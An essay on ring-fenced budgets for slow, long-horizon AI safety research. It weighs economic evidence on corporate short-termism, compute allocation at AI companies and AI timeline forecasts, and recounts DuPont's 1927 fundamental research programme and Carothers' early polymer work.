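# Ring-fenced budgets as protection for neglected, long-horizon AI safety research

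## What a ring-fenced research budget is, and which safety research is slow

A ring-fenced research budget is money, or some other resource, that an organisation may spend only on a named kind of research. The term is common in British public finance. North Somerset Council, a local authority in England, uses it for money that can be spent only on a specific thing. AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and it includes alignment, the work of making systems act as people intend. Much of this research happens inside companies whose income depends on selling ever more capable systems. Some of it is slow, unfashionable and far from any product. One proposal is to guarantee that part a supply of money, staff or computing power that managers cannot take back when commercial pressure rises.

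### What a guarantee has to settle

A budget can have a fixed purpose without having a fixed size. The Scottish Government's *Finance and Public Administration Committee* guide to its 2022–23 budget contains an example. The British government pays every year for certain programmes in Scotland, chiefly student loans and the pensions of teachers and health service staff, and Treasury rules forbid the Scottish Government to spend that money on anything else. The amount changes from year to year with demand. A research guarantee also needs to set an amount, because a company could follow a rule about purpose with a budget of one dollar.

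The simplest budget is a fixed amount, but in AI a fixed amount quickly shrinks as a share of the total. The scarcest shared resource in an AI company is compute, the chip time used to train, test and run models. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company whose compute doubles every six months, which is about how fast spending on compute grew at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A constant 5 percent share of that company's compute doubles in six months, while a fixed quantity that starts at 5 percent of the total falls to 1.25 percent after a year. A pledge stated as a percentage can still be a fixed quantity. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of its compute to alignment in 2023, it meant 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

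A budget set as a share of a total grows with that total, but its size depends on which total is used. Six percent of a company's research compute may be four or five percent of all its compute, and a different percentage of its staff. A minimum share leaves managers free to allocate more, and it can be set to take effect only when some condition is met. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026) wants companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, and more after that. The writer puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169.

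A ring-fenced budget can protect money, compute, posts or time, and the choice of resource matters as much as the amount. Money cannot buy chips at short notice, though it seems the most flexible resource. Anthropic reports that it procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A research group with a guaranteed $10 million but no place in the queue for chips can therefore do less than its budget suggests. Protected compute is of little use to a theorist who needs two colleagues. People in protected posts can still end up spending their time on other work. A rule that gives every researcher one day a week for long-term questions is easy to announce, but hardly anyone outside the team can tell whether the day is really free.

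A ring-fence also depends on who holds the resource, who can break the rule and who checks. In the Scottish case one body spends the money and another makes the rule. Inside a company the chief executive usually does both, so the guarantee lasts only as long as the chief executive wants it to, unless a contract, a board, a statute or an outside owner of the money prevents a change. Compute is easier to check than most things. Anthropic described it as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. But an evaluator who can see that ten thousand chips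 ran all week still has to find out what they ran. Gan points out that telling safety research from capability research, which is meant to make systems more able, is harder than counting chips.

### Five ways a guarantee can fail

Guarantees fail in five ways, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| Failure | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Raid | Managers take protected resources for another purpose in spite of the rule. | A week before a product launch, a chief executive borrows the theory group's chips and never gives them back. |
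| Erosion | The protected sum shrinks relative to prices or to the organisation's total, though nobody breaks a rule. | A donor pays a laboratory $5 million a year for ten years, during which the cost of hiring a researcher triples. |
| Relabelling | The organisation meets the guarantee by changing what counts as the protected activity. | A company that owes a tenth of its compute to safety research begins to count the spam filter in its email product. |
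| Drift | Protected resources move toward quicker or more fashionable work that still counts under the rule. | A team with five secure years to develop a theory of machine goals spends the third year testing chatbots, because conferences like those papers. |
| Offset | Somebody cuts other support for an activity because it now has a guaranteed budget. | A ministry opens a protected fund for AI theory, and universities stop paying theorists out of their general income. |

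Only the raid plainly breaks the rule, so an auditor who looks for violations may miss the other problems. The auditor can detect erosion by comparing the budget with prices or with the organisation's total budget. To find an offset, the auditor has to read the accounts of other budgets, perhaps at other institutions. Drift is the hardest to detect, because the money is still in the protected budget and the staff are doing real safety research. It takes someone who knows the field well to notice that they are no longer working on the original question.

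People who write rules for AI companies have given relabelling the most attention. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, looked for a definition of capability work that would still hold if companies reframed their activities to escape it. They preferred to class some harmless work as capability work rather than let real capability work through under another name. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, are about as strict, and count anything with any positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, even if it also helps safety. They add that work can be misclassified without anyone intending to deceive.

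A definition this strict excludes some work that most people would call safety research, such as making a model follow its instructions more reliably, because that work also makes a better product. It also gives a team that wants protected compute a reason to prefer projects with no commercial use at all. That might suit the slowest research well, but it would suit much other safety research badly.

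### Three uses for the same chips

In Gan's account, a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models, uses its compute in three ways. It runs finished models to answer customers' questions and do their coding tasks, which is called inference. It does capability research, which means training stronger models and testing better methods. And it does safety research. Much of the hardware can do any of these, but an hour of chip time can go to only one. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also warns in the filing that some infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs, so the compute is less interchangeable than the phrase implies.

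Safety research faces strong competition for that pool. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion. Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year. Together, these figures imply that each dollar of compute spent on paying customers brought in several dollars of revenue. A manager who moves chips from customers to a ten-year research programme can see the lost revenue in a sales report.

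In Gan's model, which follows a company through 18 months of very fast progress, each percentage point of compute moved out of capability research delays the end of that period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The number depends on assumed values, especially how strongly research speed responds to compute, but it gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Moving ten points would cause a delay of about a month, which a company with a close competitor may consider long.

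Most compute spending already goes to research. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Two smaller Chinese developers spent an even larger share on research. MiniMax spent $142 million on it and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of that year, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half. Epoch AI found that the final training runs that produce the released models make up a small part of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. So a safety experiment competes mostly with other experiments, any of which a manager can run this week or next. Managers can therefore make many small decisions against safety research, none of which looks like a change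 of policy.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate is self-reported and covers only one week at one company. If research and development took three quarters of the company's compute, safety work would get 4.5 percent of the total. Dean and Larsen's illustration of what a public disclosure might look like has similar proportions, with 64 percent for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for research with minimal effect on capabilities, and 7 percent idle. It lists another 4 percent separately for classifiers that watch for misuse. A company could raise its reported safety share without doing more safety work by relabelling such classifiers as safety research.

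### Quick work and slow work

Some safety work gives results in days or weeks. Before a company releases a model, testers give it dangerous or deceptive tasks, score what it does and report to the people who decide on the release. Misuse filters can also be tested quickly. Engineers train a second model to recognise, for example, requests for help with a weapon, then count how many it catches and how many innocent requests it blocks. If the numbers are poor, they change the training data and try again. This work has a deadline and a measure of success, and somebody in the company is waiting for the results.

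Long-horizon research is work whose results, if any, are expected years rather than months after it starts. One example is the mathematical theory of agency. Researchers ask what it means for a system to have a goal, or under what conditions a system pursuing one would let people correct it or switch it off, and they produce definitions and theorems. Other researchers seek formal guarantees, which are proofs that a system's behaviour will stay within stated bounds. They must first define "causes no serious harm" mathematically and describe the world accurately enough for the proof to apply once the system is running in it.

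Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, includes both fast and slow research. A researcher can look for the internal trace of one behaviour and have an answer before the next release, and partial results of that sort have come without any guaranteed budget. Explaining every part of a large network's computation in a way that people can check takes far longer. Two researchers may both put "interpretability" on their budget line and have horizons that differ by years, so work under that label can easily drift from one kind to the other.

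A research horizon is also only a forecast, and AI may make it wrong. In Gan's scenario, stronger models do the capability research, so it runs ten times faster at the end of the 18 months than at the start, for the same compute. The baseline includes no comparable speed-up for safety research. Theorists might finish what looks like a decade's work much sooner if they got one, but otherwise a result due in ten years would arrive long after the period of danger in Gan's model.

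Compute figures are a poor measure of this research. A researcher working on theories of agency may use almost no compute, and Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computation as negligible for their purposes, which is reasonable in a rule meant to slow capability research. But a company could double or close its theory group without noticeably changing the share of its compute that goes to safety. Guaranteed posts or working time would protect the most mathematical of the slow research better than guaranteed compute.

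### Unpopular and undervalued

People who want to protect slow research usually call it neglected, which in the plain sense means that it has a small share of the total compute, money, researchers or papers. Measurements of these shares are less reliable than they look. The online analysis *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used the companies' published research, and readers immediately found problems with it. The companies publish little of their capability research on language models, which makes safety's share look larger than it is. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also publishes a lot of other science, which lowers its own figure. A count of papers can therefore overstate or understate safety's share, and none of the figures so far, including Anthropic's 6 percent, separates slow safety research from quick.

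Even if a perfect count showed that almost nobody works on formal guarantees, it would not follow that more people should. Hardly any mathematicians look for a way to trisect any given angle with ruler and compass, because Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no general method exists. A field can be empty because the people who looked at it saw that its questions were badly posed, or that no available method could answer them. Calling research undervalued is a stronger claim than saying that few people do it. It means that the next dollar or researcher would do more good there than where they would otherwise go.

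Small fields have the advantage that early contributions tend to be worth more than late ones. Gan builds this into the model by assuming that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent of all compute therefore raises the model's rate of learning by only about a fifth. These assumptions describe safety research as a whole, and the return on any one slow programme could be much higher, or nil.

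A low count is evidence that work is undervalued when people pass it over for reasons unrelated to its merit, perhaps because the results would come after they have changed jobs or would help competitors as much as themselves. A guaranteed budget might correct that mistake. But if people pass the research over because it has poor prospects, the guarantee would protect it from a sound judgement, and the better the ring-fence held, the more effective that protection would be. Assessing a ring-fence for slow safety research therefore requires finding out both whether the guarantee protects the work and whether the protected work is useful.

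## The argument that guaranteed money protects slow research, premise by premise

The case for ring-fencing slow safety research fits in a sentence: companies under commercial pressure neglect it, so somebody should guarantee it a budget. The conclusion needs more support than that. It follows only if all of these claims are true:

1. Short-term pressure starves slow research of resources.
2. Some of the starved research is valuable.
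3. It lacks money, posts or chips, rather than capable people or workable ideas.
4. A guarantee, once somebody gives it, will hold.
5. The results will come in time to matter.

A sceptic who thinks each of the five claims is 80 percent likely to be true, and that they are independent, should give the whole argument about a 33 percent chance of being right. That may be enough to justify a cheap guarantee, but it is a poor basis for an expensive one. Economists have studied short-term pressure and the value of commitment for decades, mostly in listed companies, drug development and university laboratories. They have much less evidence on the other claims, and hardly any of their evidence concerns AI.

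### Why managers cut work that is worth keeping

Commercial pressure does not obviously hurt slow research. If a ten-year programme is worth more than it costs, cancelling it makes the company less valuable, and investors who notice will pay less for its shares. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes how this protects long projects in a well-functioning market: a shareholder who sells next month still gains from an investment that pays off in ten years, because the share price rises as soon as investors learn of it. The economist Michael Jensen concluded in the 1980s that managers are short-sighted only when they care too little about the share price or misunderstand it.

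Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that this does not follow, even if investors are perfectly rational. In its model, investors judge a company by its earnings because high earnings this year tend to mean high earnings later. Managers can raise this year's earnings by skipping good investments that outsiders cannot see, but this lowers next year's earnings by more. Investors know this and discount every company's reported earnings to allow for it. A manager who makes the investments has the company's earnings discounted anyway, so managers keep skipping them even though investors are not fooled.

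The damage depends on three quantities. Let r be the return that shareholders require, π the fraction of their own shares that managers expect to sell at today's price, and α the amount by which investors raise their forecast of future yearly earnings when this year's earnings rise by one dollar. Managers skip every hidden investment that returns less than h, where

1 + h = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r).

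If managers plan to sell nothing, π is zero and the hurdle h equals r, as it should. If r is 10 percent, π is 0.1 and α is 0.2, h is 47 percent, and managers turn down hidden projects that would return four times what shareholders require. If α is 0.05 instead, h is 28 percent.

Stein used α to explain why young biotechnology companies could lose money for years and still have high share prices. Investors could learn little from current earnings about a drug that did not exist yet. A money manager joked to him that analysts of such companies "don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The leading AI companies are leaving the stage where current results are so uninformative. Anthropic's revenue already gives investors far more to extrapolate from than a laboratory without customers would.

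Stein's argument applies only to spending that outsiders cannot observe, and he expected managers to avoid cutting factories and other items that are easy to see in the accounts. Shareholders can see total research spending, but usually not how it is divided. If a manager moves chips from work on a theory of machine goals to an experiment for the next model, the total stays the same and shareholders don't learn about the change. If this is the main problem, a company could reduce it by publishing the share of its research spending that goes to safety every quarter, without guaranteeing a budget.

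Stein also doubted that a research unit belongs inside a mature business, because the business may take the unit's funds to improve its own earnings. His example is Analog Devices, an American chipmaker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology companies. By the end of 1984 the subsidiary had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. Analog carried these stakes in its accounts at cost, so the small companies' expenses did not reduce its reported profit. New accounting standards ended this treatment in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. Analog's own research spending kept growing faster than its sales over the same years, so pressure on profits alone does not easily explain the fall, and one company's record cannot establish that the accounting change caused it.

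Researchers inside a company face a related problem with their managers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee who divides attention between work the employer can measure and work it cannot. Its main illustration is a teacher who spends less time on curiosity and clear writing because a bonus depends on pupils' test scores. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work, and d the amount of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. A bonus for measured work benefits the employer only if B₁ − dB₂ is positive. Suppose one more safety test before a release is worth 10 to a company, and the same effort on theory is worth 15. If each extra test displaces half that much theory work, the company gains 2.5 per test. If it displaces 0.8 as much, the company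 loses 2 per test.

When the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract can be a flat wage with no bonus, because people do some good work unprompted, as many researchers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that the two jobs differ as much as possible in how measurable they are. That favours a separate group of theorists over a rule that gives every researcher one day a week for long-term questions. It also means a guaranteed budget will not prevent drift if the company keeps promoting its theorists for the number of tests they run.

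### What companies do under pressure

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 financial executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York. They received answers from 401 companies, a response rate of 10.4 percent. One question asked what the company might do if it was about to miss its earnings target for the quarter. Of those who answered, 80 percent agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent agreed that it might delay a new project, even if that meant sacrificing a little value. Among technology companies, the figures were 90 and 72 percent.

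Another question, closer to Stein's model, asked the executives about a project of ordinary risk that offered 16 percent when the company's capital cost 12 percent a year. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the project would leave earnings exactly where stock analysts expected them. They put it at 59 percent if the same project would push earnings ten cents a share below a forecast that the company could otherwise meet. These figures are average probabilities, not shares of executives.

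The survey is decent evidence that earnings pressure affects research budgets, but weak evidence of how much it reduces them. Nine in ten of the executives did not reply, and those who agreed that their company might cut "discretionary spending" could have meant advertising rather than research. Graham and colleagues also interviewed 20 executives, and 15 thought that every company would or should take such steps to reach a target, so long as the sacrifice was not too large. A small sacrifice each quarter may do little harm to a six-month project, but the harm could add up over the forty quarters of a ten-year programme.

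Other economists doubt that companies are short-sighted overall. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago argued in 2017 that critics had been making this accusation since about 1980, and that if they had been right, decades of underinvestment would have produced weak profits by then. Instead, American corporate profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy, and investors were putting large sums into young companies with no earnings. Jensen had earlier noted that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment. Stein has a good answer to Jensen. If managers accept only projects that clear a 47 percent hurdle, any project they announce is probably excellent, and investors are right to bid up the shares.

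Kaplan's point about profits is harder to dismiss, even though large companies cut much of their basic research over the same decades. But a company can invest wisely for its shareholders and still neglect research that mostly benefits others. Much safety research is like this, since a method for keeping AI systems under control would protect competitors and the public as well as the company that paid for it. Patient investors would not solve this problem, because the company would be neglecting the work out of self-interest.

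The best evidence from actual research spending comes from cancer drugs. A company that tests a cancer treatment usually has to wait to see whether patients live longer, so a trial in patients with advanced disease ends sooner than a trial of early treatment or prevention. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) used this difference and found that private investment favors the shorter trials. Companies might have other reasons to prefer late-stage patients, such as demand or easier science. Comparing types of cancer helps with this objection, because for some cancers regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival.

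According to the policy institute IFP, American regulators rely on such measurements in 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 percent for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. Budish and colleagues estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23 percent.

The study's theoretical model allows for two causes. Managers may be short-sighted, or they may be responding sensibly to fixed patent terms, which long trials partly use up. A critic on the economics website Econlib complained that the study's title hides how much the patent system and the drug regulator contribute. The complaint is fair. The study is convincing evidence that private money avoids slow projects, but weaker evidence of why, and this limits what it can show about AI companies, whose research horizons have little to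 do with patents or drug approval.

### Whether the neglected work is good, and what it lacks

Budish and colleagues also estimated the harm from missing cancer research, and Williams explains the method in *What inventions are we missing?* (2019), the slides for a talk. They compared survival for blood cancers and other cancers, and from the gap estimated a loss of 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, this comes to 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at the standard value of $100,000 a year. The calculation attributes the whole gap to missing research. If the other cancers are inherently harder to treat, the true loss is smaller.

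Safety research has no counterpart to the survival curve, so nobody can make even this rough estimate for a theory of agency. The cancer study suggests a remedy other than a guaranteed budget. Williams concluded that policymakers should let companies rely on valid surrogate endpoints and should subsidise projects that take a long time to reach the market. A trustworthy early sign of progress would help theorists in the same way, because a manager who can see a project advancing has less reason to cancel it. The sign would have to be valid, though. If managers counted theorems, researchers would produce more of them, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem would return.

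Money helps only if someone can use it well. Suppose a fund guarantees twenty posts in the theory of agency and ten qualified people apply. The fund can hire those ten and leave the rest of the money unspent, accept weaker candidates, or raise salaries and draw theorists away from universities where they were already doing the same work. None of these options adds twenty posts' worth of good research. Secure posts may eventually draw students into the field, but a doctorate takes about five years. Drug companies could respond to shorter trials because they had a large supply of biologists and doctors to hire, which the theory of agency lacks. Counting the good applicants and proposals that existing funders turn away for lack of money would be the easiest way to find out whether money is the constraint.

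### Eleven chances to cancel

An invented example shows how the credibility of a guarantee can matter more than its size. A laboratory can assign a team to one of two three-year projects. Project A returns 1 unit of value every quarter, or 12 in all. Project B returns nothing until the end, when it has a one-half chance of returning 30. If the laboratory interrupts neither project, B is the better choice because it returns 15 on average.

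But managers review B at the end of each of its first 11 quarters, and they sometimes cancel it for reasons unrelated to its merit, perhaps because a product launch needs the staff. If B has an 85 percent chance of surviving each review, its chance of surviving all 11 is 0.85^11, or about 17 percent, so B is worth 0.17 × 15, or about 2.5. The table gives B's value for other survival rates. Its last column assumes that after a cancellation the team moves to A for the remaining quarters.

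| Chance of surviving each review | Chance of surviving all 11 | Value of B | Value of B if the team can move to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17% | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 31% | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 57% | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| 98% | 80% | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 15.0 | 15.0 |

B matches A at a survival rate of about 98 percent, or about 96 percent if the team can move. Extra money is a poor substitute for security here. If a bigger budget doubled B's payoff to 60, B would still be worth only 5 at 85 percent survival with no move to A. The payoff would have to reach about 143 for B to match A. Raising the survival rate to 95 percent would increase B's value more than doubling the payoff would, without extra money.

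These reviews do only harm because the managers learn nothing from them. Suppose the managers could learn for certain, from a single review after the first quarter, whether B would succeed. The laboratory would continue B in the half of cases where it would succeed and move the team to A in the other half. B would then be worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 11, or 20.5, which is 5.5 more than it is worth with no reviews. A guarantee that rules out every cancellation therefore loses value, and it loses the most when reviewers are good judges. The ideal guarantee would stop managers from cancelling B to staff a product launch but let them cancel it because it had failed.

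In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how an employer should reward people for trying things that will probably fail. In his model, a worker has two periods and can use a familiar method, with a known chance of success, or a new one that is probably worse. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and the new one, once it has worked, has an 80 percent chance of working again. The new method is then worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least 0.5/1.3, or 38 percent, because the worker can go back to the familiar method after a failure. With nine later periods in which to use the discovery, 14 percent is enough, which is the simplest form of the economic argument for long horizons.

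A bonus for early success pushes the worker back to the familiar method. In Manso's best contract for exploration, the worker earns nothing for success in the first period alone, but a lot for success in both periods. The contract may also pay for an early failure, since failing can be good evidence that the worker tried the new method. A worker who fails twice may therefore earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

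Manso proved that a series of short contracts cannot replace a long one when a new method demands enough extra effort from the worker, because no such series will get anyone to try it. For familiar work, short contracts do just as well. The difference arises because someone trying a new method has to believe today in a reward that comes much later. A company that intends to protect its theorists but cannot convince them of this will therefore get the same cautious work as one that intends to break its word.

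More job security is not always better in the model. The threat of dismissal discourages both exploration and idleness, so the employer should dismiss people more readily if idleness is the greater danger. Explorers also need prompt feedback so that they know when to give up, which means tenure without feedback would meet only half of Manso's conditions.

His corporate example resembles a ring-fence. Bank of America set aside 25 branches as test sites for new services and paid for the experiments from a central fund, so that a failure would not hurt the budget of the division that tried it. The bank told the team running the experiments to expect 30 percent of them to fail, but in the first year only 10 percent did. "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted," the team's leader explained. The team still chose safe experiments, even though it had its own money and explicit permission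 to fail. Senior executives considered raising the target to 40 percent, but that would have helped only if the team had believed that they would accept the failures.

Manso, Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin tested the theory on working scientists in a study published in 2011, which Manso cites as evidence that patient funding encourages creativity. They followed biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators. The institute, an American charity, funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and is lenient at the first review. The comparison group was scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. NIH grants are shorter, pay for specified projects, and are hard to renew after a failure. The economists weighted the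 comparison group to resemble the Hughes investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

A Hughes appointment was estimated to increase the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number that ranked in the top one percent for citations by 96 percent. Hughes investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work.

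Selection may explain some of this result, because the institute tries to pick scientists who are about to do great work, and its judges may see promise that does not yet show in a publication record. The extra failures help to answer this objection, since a committee that was merely good at spotting future successes should not have picked people who went on to fail more often. They don't answer it completely, because scientists who publish 39 percent more papers will produce some extra failures through volume alone. An appointment also brings money and prestige, and the study cannot fully separate their effects from those of the institute's patience. It is still the best evidence that protected scientists attempt harder things and sometimes succeed. But the protection came from a wealthy charity with no product to launch, and it went to people who were already among the best in their field.

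### Whether the results come in time

All of this evidence comes from fields that had time to wait for results, which AI safety may not have. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, which would also give slow research more time. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human research team without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

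Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. They infer that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. Their simpler extrapolations give an arrival date for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

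Suppose that the two invented projects both start at the beginning of 2027, and that with probability p, research finished after that year comes too late to help. A has produced 4 units by the end of the year, so its expected value is 12 − 8p. B has produced nothing, so even with perfect protection its expected value is 15 − 15p. B is the better choice only if p is below 43 percent. If research comes too late once AI outperforms top experts, the forecasters' range for p is 35 to 65 percent, and B is better only near the low end. A ten-year programme does far worse than B.

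One reply is that the forecasts may be wrong, and these forecasters have often changed their minds. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed, but in November the dates moved sharply.

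Forecasters have also expected faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their group's scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) noted in August that very fast progress had seemed plausible for that year but had not happened.

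This record is a good reason to keep some slow research going as insurance, but not to assume that the dates will slip, because this group's revisions during 2026 all moved the dates earlier. Still, even the November numbers leave at least a 35 percent chance that AI will not surpass top experts in 2027, and a society in that position would want to have started its slow research already.

More hopefully, AI labour may shorten the slow projects themselves. If a programme needs ten years of human work and has finished one when AI makes research ten times as fast, the speed-up for capability research in Gan's scenario, the remaining nine years of work would take less than eleven months. But if AI cannot speed up a fifth of that work, perhaps because people have to understand and agree on the results, those nine years of work would take about two and a half years. Capability research would also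 be accelerating, and someone would have to assign AI researchers to the slow safety questions instead of using the same chips for other work. A guaranteed share of compute, which does little for a theorist today, could then become a theory group's most useful protection.

People would also have to trust the work. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so the system doing the safety research might itself be unsafe. Software can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it, but it cannot check whether the theorem's definition of "serious harm" matches what people care about. A subtly wrong definition would make the proof worthless.

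Supporters of slow research can therefore argue that groundwork done now would guide the AI labour later. A small group could spend a year stating the problems precisely, recording which approaches have failed and why, and learning to recognise a bad answer. People would need this groundwork most if they could not trust an AI system's judgement about safety, even if its research judgement were better than any human's. The objection that such a system would not need a human's list of problems works only if they can trust its judgement about safety. The groundwork could be ready by the end of 2027, so it needs a guarantee of about a year, which is much easier to make credible than a guarantee of ten.

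## DuPont's fundamental research programme, 1927 to the late 1930s

In 1927 the American chemical company DuPont began paying scientists to do research with no product in view. Within eight years they had discovered nylon and neoprene, an early synthetic rubber. SCI's *Changing face of innovation in the US chemical industry* (2016) calls the approach "The DuPont Model", in which a company hires smart chemists and supports them, and they invent materials that sell. The programme is a good test of the argument for protected research because DuPont expected to make money from it and the Great Depression began two years after it started.

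### What Stine asked for

DuPont's managers had disagreed about slow research for decades. According to Hounshell's *Measuring the Return on Investment in R&D* (1998), in 1910 they asked two of the company's laboratories how much each had added to profits over three years. The Eastern Laboratory, which worked only on high explosives, picked four of its projects and showed that every dollar of research had returned about three. The Experimental Station, which did broader work, could show no direct return, and its head replied that three years was too short. In 1913, after DuPont lost an antitrust case, the army and navy intervened to let it keep all its military powder capacity because they valued the Station's research. World War I began a year later, and DuPont made a fortune from the powder, a return that nobody could have included in the 1910 calculation.

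From 1922 each of DuPont's four production departments had its own research division. A separate Chemical Department at the Experimental Station, outside Wilmington, Delaware, looked for new kinds of business. In December 1926 the department's director, Charles Stine, sent the company's Executive Committee a memo proposing "pure science work", meaning research to discover new facts rather than to apply known ones. According to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*, Stine argued that such work would raise DuPont's prestige, help it recruit chemists with doctorates and strengthen its ties with universities, and that it might also produce something of practical value. Only the last benefit required a useful discovery, so the committee could approve the plan without forecasting one.

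The committee approved a slightly modified version in March 1927. According to *Nylon*, a magazine history of the fibre in Distillations, Stine received $25,000 a month, instructions to hire 25 of the best chemists he could find, and money for a new laboratory, which DuPont's chemists soon named Purity Hall. *Elmer Keiser Bolton* (Joyce, 1983) gives the sum as $250,000, which is ten months at that rate. The American Chemical Society describes a continuing programme and mentions no end date.

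A full year at $25,000 a month comes to $300,000. That was about 6 percent of the $5 million a year that DuPont spent on all research and technical work in this period, according to Mueller's *The Origins of the Basic Inventions Underlying Du Pont's Major Product and Process Innovations* (1962). In 1934 the company spent more than three times that $300,000 on rayon research alone.

The grant specified a purpose and an amount, and it went to a central department rather than to managers with products to sell. But the Executive Committee could end it at any time, and chemists outside the company understood this. Stine had trouble hiring because academics doubted that a company would let them do pure research. Wallace Carothers, an instructor in organic chemistry at Harvard, was also reluctant, and accepted only after Stine convinced him that he could work on whatever interested him, with an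 ample budget and a salary of $6,000, nearly double what Harvard paid. Manso's model predicts this difficulty, because a company's promise to be patient attracts only researchers who believe it.

### Building long molecules

Chemists in the 1920s disagreed about the structure of polymers such as rubber and cellulose. Many thought a polymer was a clump of small molecules held together by an unknown force. The German chemist Hermann Staudinger argued that it consisted of very long molecules with ordinary chemical bonds along their whole length. Carothers planned to test this by building long molecules out of small ones, using reactions so well understood that nobody could doubt the structure of the result.

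In a letter of 9 November 1927, reproduced in Caveman Chemistry's *DuPont (Plastics)*, Carothers called the idea "a little fantastic" and hoped for molecules with 300 or 400 carbon atoms. He also pointed out that the work was relevant to rubber and cellulose. DuPont already made rayon from cellulose and had been looking for a synthetic rubber since 1925, so even its purest research was closely related to its business.

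Carothers started work on 6 February 1928. His group combined acids and alcohols that had a reactive group at each end. Each time two molecules joined, they released a molecule of water, and the free ends could react again, so the chain grew. The products were polyesters, but their molecular weights did not rise above about 4,000. Under what chemists now call Carothers's equation, the average chain contains 1/(1 − p) units, where p is the fraction of end groups that have reacted. The average is 20 units at 95 percent and 100 units at 99 percent. The chains stayed short because water left in the mixture split some of the joints again, which kept p too low.

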